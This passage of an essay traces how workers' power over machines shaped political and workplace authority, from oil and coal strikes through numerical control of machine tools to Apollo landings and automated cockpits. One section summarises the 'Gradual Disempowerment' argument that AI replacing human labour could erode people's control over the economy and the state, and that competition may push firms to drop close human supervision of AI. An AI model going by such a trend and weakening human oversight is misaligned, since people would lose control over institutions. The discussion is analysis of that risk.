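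The second half of the claim fits Iran better. At the end of December, Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of the religious opposition, set up a committee to coordinate the strikes and persuade some of the strikers to produce fuel for domestic use. By late January it was overseeing almost the whole industry, including export permits. The workers had elected strong local committees but had no national organisation that could compete with Khomeini's committee. In a second article for the Weekly Worker, Jafari adds that the workers still had practical control of production as political control passed to Khomeini and his allies. The strikes had helped bring down the monarchy, but the new authorities marginalised the left-wing strike leaders and eventually dissolved the workers' councils.

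### Pipes or politics?

Mitchell's critics think he gives too much credit to pipes and railways. Labban (2013), in *Book Review*, objects that newspapers, political parties and shared ideas also turned scattered strikes into a movement. He points out that Luxemburg considered political education the most lasting result of a mass strike. He also finds a contradiction in the book's account of oil. Governments and oil companies interrupted the flow for their own purposes, so he argues that something other than oil's physical properties must explain why workers could not. He accuses Mitchell of being selective, since the book plays down the American oil strikes of 1945–46 and leaves out the Mexican ones that led to nationalisation in 1938.

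Two readers defended Mitchell in comments below the review. One replied that he does not eliminate human agency, because energy networks and political relations shape each other. The other replied that no book can account for everything. Mitchell's earlier article supports their case, because he wrote there that the workers' power came "not just" from their organisations, and he included the Mexican strike of 1937 among the decisive actions by oil workers. But in the book he emphasised the coal itself more and called class culture and political organisation "weak ties".

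Labban has the stronger argument. Britain's miners won a minimum wage law in 1912 but lost in 1926, although they supplied much the same network both times. Coal also brought little power to the miners of Fushun in Manchuria, who worked in open pits under autocratic Japanese rule. A good position in the network gives workers an opportunity, but their ability to use it depends on their organisation and on what their opponents are willing to do.

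The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz disputes a different step. He denies that a transition from coal to oil took place, because using each fuel increased demand for the other. Steelmakers burned coal to make the metal for cars and oil equipment, while mining companies used oil to dig and transport coal. The Pensive Quill (2025) concludes, in a review of his work, that the supposed transition cannot have reshaped the relationship between labour and political power. That conclusion goes too far, because Mitchell needs to show only that certain governments became able to do without certain miners, which could happen even while the world burned more coal. Open-cast mining could have the same effect without any change of fuel, since a company with large machines needs fewer miners per tonne.

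### Needed, whatever their judgement

The dispute about fuels rests on the claim that miners had influence because other people needed their labour and could not quickly replace it. A miner might also know better than any manager when a roof was about to fall, which would be an argument from competence. But a strike would have caused just as bad a shortage if every miner had had poor judgement. Nobody had to ask whether their judgement was good, as one would with a clerk who checks a machine's decisions.

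The argument from refusal therefore holds even if a machine makes better decisions than the miner, but it fails as soon as a machine can do his work. The ability to refuse also gives power to whoever is hard to replace, for good purposes or bad, and strikers can hurt people who have no part in the dispute. In January 1979, for example, most Iranian households could not heat their homes.

Miners were in the pits because that was how companies got coal, and an owner who found a cheaper method had no reason to consider the effect on democracy. It is also not obvious that anyone should have kept them there for democracy's sake. The 1906 disaster at Courrières, in northern France, killed more than a thousand miners. Lewis Mumford, a historian of technology, described the stokers whom oil replaced as emancipated galley slaves. If people need a way to make the powerful listen, it would be better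 if it did not require them to shovel coal. Votes, legal rights and property are obvious candidates, but it is less clear how well they would protect people whose labour nobody needed.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state simply because AI systems replaced them in one role after another, without any machine deliberately seizing power. It says people keep institutions roughly in line with what they want in two ways. They have explicit influence through voting and choosing what to buy, and implicit influence because institutions need them to work, pay taxes and serve in armies. Governments have therefore had practical reasons to educate their citizens and give them political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence is easy to overlook because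 no society has ever been without it.

Competition drives the process they describe. A company that insists on close human supervision of its AI systems may lose business to one that does not, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. As AI takes over more work, unions lose leverage and less money goes to workers, who for over a century have received about 60 per cent of American GDP. The state collects more tax from AI profits and less from wages, so it has less to lose by neglecting its citizens. It may also depend less on soldiers and police officers who can refuse an order.

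Earlier machines usually took over particular tasks, and displaced workers could move to others. A miner's son could become a lorry driver or a clerk. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could eventually do the new jobs as well. They argue that taxing the profits to give everyone an income would leave people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. They suggest tracking labour's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, among other measures, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

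Their historical precedent is the rentier state, a government that lives on income such as oil revenue and so has less need of its taxpayers. The comparison has some force, because countries that depend on oil exports tend to be less democratic, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Iran also complicates the comparison, because in 1978 the shah could neglect most taxpayers but could not do without a few per cent of the workforce. Partial automation might likewise make the remaining workers more powerful, as it did for the mule minders until their jobs were automated too.

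Democracies spend heavily on pensioners and on people too ill to work, which suggests that votes and moral concern give people some protection even when their work is not needed. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these habits developed in societies that needed most adults to work, and that nobody knows how long they would last in a society that did not. That worry is reasonable, but it makes their thesis hard to test in advance.

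*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar accounts for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people gradually lose power. This matters for the forecast because people who are losing their jobs can still vote and, for a time, strike. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to turn politics and public opinion against such resistance. Even if AI progress stalled, their conditional claim could still be true: if institutions need people less, they may treat them worse.

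In Western Europe, the vote and the welfare state outlasted the miners' power to stop the supply of coal, which is somewhat reassuring. But employers still needed the miners' children and grandchildren in other jobs, so this history does not show what would happen to those rights if employers needed hardly anyone.

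## Machine tools and the question of who writes the program

Machinists in American factories after the Second World War had some of the coal miners' power, because their employers could not make metal parts without them. Their skill gave them a further advantage, because they decided how fast to cut and their managers could seldom prove that they could have gone faster. Between 1946 and 1952, engineers found two ways to run the machines from a tape. One was to record a machinist at work, and the other was to have someone in an office write the instructions.

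Machine tools cut metal to shape. On a lathe, the metal spins while a cutter moves along it. On a milling machine, the cutter spins and a table carries the metal past it. Car makers already had automatic equipment that made millions of copies of a single part, but workshops used machine tools for small batches of many different parts, so an automatic machine tool would be useful only if it could switch easily from one part to the next.

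### One part, two tapes

Suppose a workshop needs 50 steel plates, each with one rounded corner. With record-playback, a machinist makes the first plate himself. He clamps a piece of steel to the table of a milling machine, chooses a cutter, and decides how deep and how fast to cut. He works the handles for the straight edges, and for the corner he may use a stylus that follows a template. If the cutter starts to chatter, he slows down. As he works, a recorder stores the machine's movements on magnetic tape. For the other 49 plates, somebody clamps a fresh piece of steel in place and the machine repeats the movements from the tape.

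With numerical control, the work starts in an office with a drawing. A programmer chooses the cutter, the speed and the order of the cuts, then turns the cutter's path into a list of coordinates. Early machines built up curves from short straight lines. A line that spans an angle *θ* of a circle of radius *r* strays from the curve by at most *r*(1 − cos(*θ*/2)). To keep the cutter within a thousandth of an inch of a quarter-circle with a 2-inch radius, the programmer needs 25 lines. The list goes onto a punched tape, which drives the machine for all fifty plates.

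The machinist's judgement therefore shapes the first tape as he cuts metal, while the programmer's shapes the second before any cutting starts. Both machines have a control loop that compares the table's position with the position on the tape and corrects the difference, but neither detects what is happening to the steel. Somebody still has to watch for faults, as the minder of a self-acting mule did. *Social choice in machine design*, by the historian David Noble (1979), quotes an operator on what can go wrong. Drills wander, cutters wear down, and a casting that bends slightly in its clamps springs back on release, so a flat cut becomes curved.

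### General Electric records a machinist

*Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011; first published in 1984), the best-known history of the two methods, begins the story of record-playback with a strike that stopped every General Electric plant in the United States in January 1946. In March the company gave the workers a rise of 18.5 cents an hour. That November, *Fortune* magazine published "Machines Without Men", which promised equipment that would never tire or ask for higher wages. The article inspired Lowell Holmes, a young engineer at the company's works in Schenectady, New York. By 1947 he and his colleague Lawrence Peaslee had a lathe that could repeat recorded movements to within a thousandth of an inch, as accurately as the template-following machines then on sale. The engineers did all the cutting for the recordings themselves and did not tell the union.

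They expected that an operator could erase a mistake and record that section again, or cut out the pauses when the machinist had stopped to measure. The method needed no computer or mathematics. John Diebold, an early writer on automation, thought it could bring automatic machining to job shops, the small businesses that make parts to order.

Record-playback would have kept some machinists at the centre of production while reducing the demand for others. Nobody at General Electric designed it to protect machinists. Holmes's boss called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", and its promoters hoped it would let employers hire cheaper operators for the rest of the work. In the example of the plates, one skilled person makes the first and less skilled people can make the other 49.

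General Electric never found a market for the system. The demonstration model had about two hundred electronic tubes and controlled only two dimensions. Its motors followed their signals imperfectly during both recording and playback, so the errors added up. The engineers had not yet worked out how to record slowly and play back fast. The company also dealt only with machine-tool builders, who did not want to make their own designs obsolete, and small workshops never heard of the system. Around 1950 the company moved Holmes to other work.

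Some visitors disliked the idea of record-playback itself. An engineer from a leading machine tool company wanted a machine that would "do what I say, not what I do". He may have meant that record-playback could only repeat what a machinist could already do. Noble also reads the remark as a complaint about authority, because the machinist who made the tape would still decide the speed and the output. A General Electric engineer, Earl Troup, told Noble that numerical control moved those decisions to management, and asked why management shouldn't have them.

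### What the Air Force paid for

Numerical control came from John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades. He was using a computer to calculate where to drill the holes that marked out a curve, and began to think it could position the drill as well. In 1949 he persuaded the US Air Force to pay for the idea and hired the Servomechanisms Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to do most of the research. The laboratory demonstrated a working numerically controlled milling machine in 1952.

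Industry was unenthusiastic, and by 1953 only one machine tool builder had put its own money into the technology. So in 1955 the Air Force committed to buy more than a hundred numerically controlled machines, install them in its contractors' factories, and pay the contractors to learn how to use them. At the time, the only complete machine was at MIT. Noble estimates that the military spent at least $62 million on the programme from 1949 to 1959.

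The Air Force wanted wing panels and engine blades with complicated curves, and it cared more about performance than price. Its requirements also affected who could write the programs. In 1956 Douglas Ross, a mathematician and engineer at MIT, devised a programming language called APT (Automatically Programmed Tools), which could direct a cutter along as many as five axes at once. APT was flexible, but it needed a large computer and programmers with mathematical training. Several aircraft companies already had simpler languages that suited them, and their staff resisted APT until senior managers, with Air Force contracts in mind, insisted on it. Noble thinks the new standard held back simpler languages for a decade. A machinist who wanted to program his own machine in 1960 would have had trouble with APT even if his employer had let him try.

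### How much did the wish for control matter?

Noble argues that the wish to control labour helped decide which technology survived. His evidence includes what the engineers told him, the strikes around them, and the secrecy of their work. Parsons, among others, kept his project from the union in his factory. Noble also describes engineers who distrusted human judgement and saw record-playback as quaint because it still relied on a craftsman's hands.

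Noble concedes that record-playback could not make the Air Force's most complex parts. A five-axis machine moves its cutter in three directions while tilting it in two more, and no machinist can guide all five movements by hand at once. The military would therefore have needed something like numerical control even if every machinist had been obedient. Noble writes that he stresses labour relations because other histories usually leave them out.

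J. Francis Reintjes, who directed the Servomechanisms Laboratory from 1953, published a history, *Numerical Control*, in 1991. He presents the laboratory's work as an engineering project to make difficult aircraft parts and to show what digital control could do. Reintjes was better placed to know his colleagues' aims than to know why factory managers liked the result. His account is compatible with much of Noble's, since managers can buy a machine to gain an advantage over machinists even if engineers built it to cut wings.

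The disagreement is mainly about ordinary parts, which made up most of the metalworking industry's output and which record-playback could have handled. The Air Force's funding of numerical control may be enough to explain why nobody developed record-playback for these parts. Eric Leaver, a Canadian engineer, built a similar system in 1947, but his company had started with $10,000 and could not compete with a programme that cost thousands of times as much. Numerical control also made design changes easier, because a programmer could alter a few numbers while a machinist might have to cut a new first part. Employers did buy record-playback where it suited the work. From 1969, the Norwegian company Trallfa sold a spray-painting robot that repeated the movements a painter had guided its arm through.

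Managers clearly knew that numerical control would give them more authority, and many welcomed it. It is much harder to show that they would have chosen record-playback without that advantage. Noble's best witnesses were recalling their motives about thirty years later, and even they mentioned record-playback's technical faults. A desire for control probably made people less patient with those faults, but it was one of several reasons for choosing numerical control.

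### Braverman and deskilling

Harry Braverman, a metalworker before he became a publisher, greatly broadened the argument about control. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that modern management separates the planning of work from its execution. Managers collect what skilled workers know, turn it into rules, and hand it back as instructions. The employer then needs to pay for skill only in the few jobs that still require it. Later writers call this transfer of knowledge and judgement from workers to machines or managers "deskilling".

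Numerical control was one of Braverman's main examples of deskilling. Machinists had once planned the cuts and made them. Now a programmer could do the planning, a clerk could prepare the tape, and an operator could load the metal. Braverman accepted that one machinist could in practice do all three jobs, but he thought employers divided them because that made the work cheaper. In his view, the technology allowed employers to deskill the work but did not force them to.

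Noble shared most of this analysis, but he criticised Braverman for assuming that employers got what they wanted. When Noble visited factories, he found that unskilled operators could not run the new machines properly. The programs had mistakes, the equipment broke down, and a collision could wreck an expensive machine. Many companies started with unskilled operators but soon changed their minds.

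Operators could also still influence the pace, because numerically controlled machines had an override, a dial that set the cutter's speed above or below the programmed speed. The dial put the operator on the loop. At Brown and Sharpe, a machine tool company, operators turned the dial down to 70 per cent of the programmed speed. Management responded by programming the machines at 130 per cent of the speed it wanted, so they ran at 91 per cent of it. Some managers locked the dials, which stopped operators from slowing production but also from adjusting the speed to produce good parts when there were problems with the metal or the cutter.

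Noble asked two managers in Connecticut why operators didn't write their own programs, many of which were simple. They said operators wouldn't know how to set the speeds, but Noble pointed out that the same people had set them on the older machines. They then said operators wouldn't understand the language, and he replied that operators often read the tapes to find out what the machine would do next. One of the managers then admitted that they didn't want operators to write the programs.

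### The experiment at Lynn

General Electric tried giving operators more authority at its aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, after several years of giving them less. It had put operators of numerically controlled lathes two pay grades below those who ran conventional ones, although they often made the same parts, arguing that the tape replaced the operator's thinking. In January 1965 the union shut the plant for 28 days and won the higher grade for them.

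Production remained poor. Managers measured success by "tape time", the share of the day a machine ran under its program, and pressed operators to reach 80 per cent. An operator who stopped the program to adjust a worn cutter saved the part but lowered his tape time. Some operators decided to work like the button-pushers managers treated them as, and let the machines turn out scrap. Staff turnover and absenteeism were the highest in the plant.

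In 1968 a group of managers concluded that the problem was how the company had designed the jobs. That autumn they started the Pilot Program with seven lathes, 21 volunteers on three shifts and no foreman. The operators chose their own lunch breaks and received a 10 per cent bonus. They inspected first pieces, made minor repairs to the fixtures that held the metal, and worked with programmers to find errors in the tapes. From June 1970 they also scheduled the work, assigned jobs, kept the records and could reject bad parts from other departments, but they refused to discipline one another.

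But the company did not let the operators write the programs, although their new authority covered almost everything else about running the machines. They had asked for a full course in numerical control, but the company taught them only the basics and nothing about writing or editing programs.

Some of the workers suspected that the company was after their knowledge, while others said they had begun to think about the job after they went home. Noble reports that output rose and losses fell once they took over the scheduling, and in 1971 the company extended the programme to about sixty people. A visiting General Motors vice-president noted less scrap and no formal grievances, although absenteeism was rising. He also noted that General Electric had never established a baseline, so nobody could settle whether the programme paid. The union cited an estimate of a $190,000 net saving, while a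 manager later put the cost at $800,000 a year. In 1972 the company, which was still measuring tape time, declared that it could find no improvement in the use of the machines.

Managers at corporate headquarters had been uneasy for some time. In 1971 a senior manager asked whether the work was costing too much, and what it would mean to delegate management's responsibilities to hourly workers in a unionised plant. The union wanted to extend the arrangement and the bonus to conventional machines, and branches at other plants were taking an interest. In March 1974 the company announced that it would withdraw from the arrangement. After a slowdown on the shop floor, it offered a "trial continuation", but with fixed lunch breaks and foremen back on every shift. The operators kept their bonus for the time being but lost most of their independence.

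Noble reads the ending as a decision by managers to protect their authority. Money probably mattered too, since paying a 10 to 16 per cent bonus across the company would have been expensive. But managers who cared only about cost would have had good reason to measure output, scrap and repairs carefully before giving up. These managers instead relied on a figure that could fall when an operator did his job well.

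### Small workshops and machinists' skills

Noble's book divided readers, according to the Society for the History of Technology's memorial to him. James Fallows reviewed it in 1984, and in a later exchange in The New York Review of Books he called it a mixture of "the masterful and the overstated". He admired the history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers and takes away their skills. That criticism applies more to some of Noble's rhetoric than to his evidence, which includes many operators who kept their skills despite their employers' plans.

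In the same exchange, B. Kuttner, who ran a computer tool and die company in Michigan, objected that Noble had studied the wrong factories. Over half of tool and die businesses had fewer than ten employees. In these workshops, Kuttner wrote, an experienced machinist usually controlled the new equipment and planned how to remove the metal before cutting began. He had never seen the change to numerical control succeed without such a person. The machinist gained a more sophisticated tool and did more of the planning, the opposite of what Braverman predicted.

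Kuttner also claimed that about 90 per cent of numerically controlled machines were in job shops. Fallows replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 per cent of these machines. But the same plants had 60 per cent of all machine tools, so by then smaller businesses had as large a share of the new technology as of machine tools in general. Kuttner exaggerated their share, but he was right that the technology no longer belonged mainly to aircraft companies. Prices had fallen, and computer numerical control (CNC) had put a small computer on the machine, where an operator could change the program.

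Downs (1981), a machinist from St. Louis, had already argued in *Technology and Productivity* that numerical control changed different jobs in different ways. Toolmakers lost skilled work because the new machines needed simpler fixtures. People who prepared machines for others perhaps needed less skill, while operators often needed more because they had to make many corrections by hand.

Downs was more pessimistic about strikes. He thought the machines could run on existing tapes for months if the programmers walked out, and that a company could replace striking operators within days by training people to load metal and press buttons. This seems to contradict what he says about the operators' skill, but a struggling company may accept bad parts for a while. The machinists were therefore in a weaker position than the coal miners, because a stored program let part of their work continue without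 them and the first visible effect of their absence would be more scrapped parts.

For *Technical and Symbolic Knowledge in CNC Machining*, Martin and Beach (1992) interviewed 30 machinists, eight machine operators and seven engineers to find out what they knew, and gave them paper-and-pencil tasks based on the stages of making a part. Twenty of the machinists had written programs, and eleven of those had written at least a hundred. All seven engineers had written at least fifty, but five had never made a part on a machine.

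People with practical experience approached the tasks differently from people with programming experience, and there were some signs that learning to program had reorganised how machinists thought. In an earlier case study, the same researchers had found that once a machinist mastered the programming language, his attention returned to the problems of cutting metal. Most participants thought the best training was practical work supplemented by classes. The study was small, and nearly all the engineers came from one source, so it cannot establish who writes better programs. But it shows that many machinists could learn to write them, which the managers in Connecticut had at first denied.

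Participants who had learned their trade on the job were less likely to write programs. A company that lets only programmers write them can therefore create the lack of skill it gives as its reason for excluding other workers. Workers who only watch the machines may also lose skills they once had.

### The Norwegian agreements

Noble found a different arrangement at a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, in the late 1970s. The factory was about as large as the plant at Lynn and made similar products on the same types of CNC machine. At Lynn, operators could not edit a program, and managers often locked the controls. A machine stopped by a faulty program at night could stand idle until a programmer arrived in the morning. At Kongsberg, operators learned programming and routinely changed the order of the cuts or rewrote whole sections. When they were satisfied, they produced a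 corrected tape, which a programmer approved before it went into the library. One programmer said he didn't mind the changes, because the operator had to make the part and knew the machine best.

The political history of this arrangement goes back to 1971, when the Norwegian Iron and Metalworkers' Union hired the government's Norwegian Computing Center to study new technology on its behalf, without the employers. The project produced textbooks for union representatives and created the post of data shop steward, whose job was to examine every computer system that management proposed. At Kongsberg, the steward looked especially for features that could monitor individual workers. The union assigned another man to watch him, in case the steward became too fond of the technology or too close to management. Formal "data agreements" with employers gave unions a right to take part in decisions about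 new systems.

Noble later changed his mind about how much this had achieved. In an interview with Shorrock and Selvaggio (1984), in *Automation Madness*, he described returning to Kongsberg and finding equipment designed to eliminate workers. The union told him it was strong enough to control staffing. About a week later, the factory announced a large layoff. Noble concluded that the agreements had given an appearance of regulation while making it easier to bring the machines in, and noted that the workers there had never opposed any equipment. He did not show that the new machines caused the layoff, which may have had other causes. But the agreements seem to have given operators more say over how they used the machines than over how many jobs remained.

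### Simondon on users who do not understand their machines

The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon had made a different argument in *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), that people overrated automation. In his view, making a machine repeat a fixed sequence rules out many possible uses. A better machine keeps what he called a margin of indeterminacy, which lets it respond to information from outside. Such machines need a person to coordinate them and interpret each to the others, a role Simondon compared to that of an orchestra conductor.

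Simondon also disagreed with Marx, who saw the factory worker as a link between machine and material and blamed the private ownership of machinery. Simondon did not deny that ownership mattered, but he thought the harm had a deeper cause. The worker operates a machine that somebody else designed and adjusts, and the owner who profits from it understands it no better. Simondon wanted the people who run a machine to maintain, adjust and improve it too, so that they would understand it and carry on its inventor's work.

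This describes Lynn rather well. The programmers there at first knew little about machining, the operators could not edit the programs, and the managers relied on a misleading measurement. It also explains why a machinist in a small workshop might enjoy numerical control while an operator of the same machine in a large factory might hate it. Simondon thought that working out what machines can do together is worthwhile in itself, and that this is a better reason for a person to be among them than catching their occasional mistakes.

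Simondon is less helpful on the question of who benefits. The operators at Kongsberg understood their machines, could rewrite the programs, and worked for a factory without private owners. On paper, this is close to what either philosopher might have asked for, but it did not prevent the layoff.

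## Pilots, from the Apollo landings to the automated cockpit

Test pilots had far more say over their machines than the operators at Lynn, but they shared the machinists' worry. When the Society of Experimental Test Pilots first met in 1957, some attendees feared that engineers would automate them out of a job, according to *Engineering Apollo* (2008), Ganssle's review of David Mindell's history of the Moon landings. Engineers who had built missiles saw little need for a pilot, because missiles had always flown without one. Pilots replied that a person on board could save an expensive vehicle when something broke, and in 1961 they got figures to support this argument.

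### Forty-four flights of the X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane released in midair by a B-52 bomber. In a paper for NASA's *Research-Airplane-Committee Report on Conference on the Progress of the X-15 Project* (1961), Robert Nagel of the Air Force Flight Test Center examined every fault on the plane's first 44 free flights. He estimated what would have happened without a pilot, without backup systems, or without either. Backups included duplicate power units, emergency instruments and valves that failed safely.

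| On board | Successful missions out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Pilot and backups (what actually flew) | 43 |
| Pilot only | 24 |
| Backups only | 20 |
| Neither | 19 |

Without a pilot or backups, the aircraft would have succeeded on 19 missions. A pilot alone would have added five successes, and backups alone would have added one. Together they added 24, so at least 18 missions needed both. A pilot can do little about a dead power unit without a spare, and a spare is not much use if nothing on board can tell when to switch to it. In *X-15 Contributions to the X-30*, Hoey gives the example of a nose wheel that came down by accident at four and a half times the speed of sound, which few designers would have prepared an automatic system to handle.

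Nagel also estimated that an X-15 with neither pilot nor backups would have crashed on 13 of the 44 flights, in a programme that had only three aircraft.

The imaginary aircraft behind these impressive figures was a weak competitor. Nagel took a plane that engineers had designed around a pilot, removed the pilot and the backups, and put in a fairly simple autopilot. Engineers designing an unmanned aircraft from the start would have built something different. Nagel found support in a Boeing study of the Bomarc, an unmanned missile. The missile succeeded on 43 per cent of its missions, exactly his estimate for the stripped X-15, and Boeing thought a pilot and backups would have raised this to 97 per cent, close to the real X-15's 98. Nagel described the studies as independent, but according to Hoey, their authors had worked out the ground rules together, which makes the match less surprising.

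A fair count also has to include people's mistakes. Wilson and Gaffney (1964), in *Man's Reliability in the X-15 Aerospace System*, found that pilots' unplanned actions had almost doubled the number of completed flights. But the launch team, which included the pilot, made 10 extra launches possible by overcoming faults and lost 13 missions through its own errors. In 1967 the pilot Michael Adams became disoriented at high altitude after an electrical fault. His X-15 went into a spin and broke up, killing him.

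### Astronauts who wanted a window

Yuri Gagarin had much less control over his spacecraft than an X-15 pilot. On his flight in April 1961 a combination lock blocked the manual controls, and the code was in a sealed envelope. Ganssle blames an authoritarian culture that would not let cosmonauts interfere. Soviet doctors had also worried that weightlessness might disturb Gagarin's mind, so the lock served as a crude test. A man who could open the envelope and enter the number was presumably sane enough to fly. (Colleagues told him the number before he took off anyway.)

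The American Mercury capsule was nearly as automatic. A chimpanzee had flown in one, and sceptics called the astronaut "spam in a can". The astronauts demanded a window, a hatch they could open themselves and better manual controls, and they largely got what they wanted. Some also wanted to steer the rocket off the launch pad. In May 1962 equipment failures forced Scott Carpenter to take manual control, and he came down safely but about 250 miles from his target. People who wanted pilots in control said he had saved the mission, while others loudly criticised his flying, both with some justification.

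The pilots were defending their profession as well as arguing about safety, and Mindell's history, *Digital Apollo*, covers both without siding with people or machines. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book, pilots and developers disagreed over whether the person in a spacecraft should be a "chauffeur", who rides in a stable machine and does little of the flying, or an "airman", who controls it. Pilots' identity depended on aircraft that needed some controlling.

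One way to separate the pilots' interest from the engineering argument is to look at which tasks they asked to control. A rocket leaving the pad needs fast, precise corrections along a path that engineers have already calculated. A person adds little to that, so a wish to steer it by hand is hard to explain except by professional pride. A person is more useful for repairing an unexpected fault in orbit, as the X-15 had shown.

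Pride may also have influenced the next generation of spacecraft. Apollo crews splashed down at sea, where a helicopter picked them up "like a bag of cats", as the astronaut Walter Cunningham put it. The Space Shuttle let them land on a runway and walk down the steps in front of a crowd. Ganssle reports Mindell's view that pilots' demands largely shaped the Shuttle's design. A winged spacecraft could land without a pilot, as the Soviet shuttle Buran did in 1988 with nobody aboard.

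### What Armstrong flew

On 20 July 1969 Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin began their descent to the Moon, which took about twelve minutes, with a computer controlling the engine and the direction of flight. About five minutes in, the computer displayed a 1202 alarm, which neither man recognised.

The cause was a radar that the astronauts would need only to find the command module again. Aldrin wanted it on in case they had to abandon the landing, and managers had agreed, but nobody told the programmers. Signals from the radar used up computing time that the landing programs needed. Unfinished jobs accumulated until the computer had no room for new ones.

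The programmers had not foreseen this fault, but they had prepared for an overload. The computer cleared its list of jobs, restarted the important ones, such as steering, and dropped the rest. In Houston, Steve Bales, a 26-year-old guidance officer, had to decide whether the landing could continue. His colleague Jack Garman, who had studied the alarm codes after a similar alarm disrupted a practice landing, advised going on unless the alarm became continuous. The alarm came back several times, once as code 1201. At this stage the people whose judgement mattered most were on Earth, and they had made many of their decisions before the launch. The programmers had handed over their tapes three months before launch so that women in a factory could weave the code into ropes of wire and magnetic cores. After that, even a single bit was extremely hard to change.

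As the landing site came into view, the computer displayed an angle, and Armstrong looked along the matching mark on his window to see where the computer was taking him. He could move the target by nudging his hand controller, and the computer would calculate a new path. A 1966 MIT report, one of Mindell's sources on the landing's design in *Digital Apollo*, called this "a manually retargeted automatic" system.

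The computer was heading for a field of boulders beside a large crater. At around 500 feet Armstrong left the automatic mode, and people often say that he then landed by hand. He did so in a limited sense:

- With his right hand he chose how far the module should tilt. The computer fired small thrusters until it reached that angle, and held it there. Because the engine pushed along the module's axis, leaning it forward carried it forward over the boulders.
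- With a switch at his left hand he changed the rate of descent, one foot per second at a time. The computer adjusted the engine's thrust to keep to the rate he had chosen.

Armstrong set the goals of two control loops, and the computer ran them. He landed with less than a minute's fuel to spare.

The argument from competence is strong here. The computer had a radar for measuring height and speed, but it could not recognise a boulder. Unmanned Surveyor probes had been landing on the Moon since 1966 with no way to detect obstacles, and two of the seven failed. All six Apollo commanders who landed took over before touchdown, although they had a program that could have landed them automatically, and probably not all of them needed to. They had trained for years to fly the last few hundred feet, and few test pilots would have chosen to watch. Armstrong would probably have wanted control even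 without a good reason to take it. The public also expected astronauts to fly the landing. A review of Mindell's book in HuffPost describes them as "overtly and visibly in command".

### Bainbridge's ironies

Airlines had a simpler reason to automate, since crews are expensive. The airliners of the early 1980s could fly with two pilots and no flight engineer, the crew member who watched the engines and other systems. The American pilots' union wanted to keep a crew of three. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that safety did not require the third person, and the job gradually disappeared. The two remaining pilots spent more of each flight supervising computers.

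Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained what was wrong with that kind of job in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is mainly about chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from aircraft. She begins with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates whatever seems possible and leaves the operator with the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought about as a job. Usually the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

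Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too far and sets it swinging around the target. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may make the same mistakes. The computer is also likely to hand over control when something has gone wrong, so an operator whose skill has faded will need more of it than usual.

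They also need to understand what is happening. Operators who control a plant by hand keep in mind a picture of its current condition and what it will do next. This picture takes time to build, and some operators come to work 15 to 30 minutes early to form it. Somebody who suddenly has to take over from a computer starts without it. General knowledge of the plant suffers too, because people recall most easily what they use often, and a classroom course is a poor substitute for practice.

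Watching the machine is no easier. In experiments after the Second World War, Norman Mackworth found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some managers made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

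Her most serious objection concerns the operator's authority. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to check them. If the computer considers more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can follow its reasoning in time. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, and has little basis for doing so if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision.

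The most reliable systems may therefore need the most expensive training, since their operators get the least practice at work. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them regular practice in a simulator. She admitted that nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has imagined. She also noted that the first people to supervise automatic plants had run them by hand, but the next generation would not have those skills.

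This argument is about what happens when automation fails, so it can hold even if automation makes such failures rare. Airline flying became much safer over the decades in which computers took over most of it. An airline could reasonably accept pilots who are somewhat worse at emergencies in exchange for far fewer emergencies, but it would still have to deal with those that remain. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) looked at three fields that depend on complex technology and found that better equipment had not removed the problem.

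### Four and a half minutes over the Atlantic

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The aircraft was an Airbus A330, which measures its airspeed with small forward-facing tubes called pitot probes. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. Normally, the A330's computers prevent the pilots from stalling it. If the computers lose reliable airspeed readings, they switch to a mode called alternate law, in which the pilots can stall the aircraft.

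Searchers recovered the flight recorders from the seabed in 2011. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructs what happened. All times are in Universal Time.

At about 02:00 the captain, who had nearly 11,000 flying hours, went to rest, leaving two co-pilots to cross a belt of tropical storms. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat, who was flying, was 32 and had 2,936 hours. The one on the left was 37 and had 6,547.

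At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust control did too. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes. The pilot on the right said he had the controls. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he corrected this with large movements of his sidestick while pulling the nose up. A stall warning sounded briefly. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60.

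Eleven seconds later the pilot on the left said they had lost the speeds. He began to read out messages from a screen that lists faults, but none identified the problem. The nose had risen to 11 degrees and the aircraft was climbing fast. He noticed the climb and several times told his colleague, who was flying, to go down. His colleague lowered the nose a little, but not enough to stop the climb.

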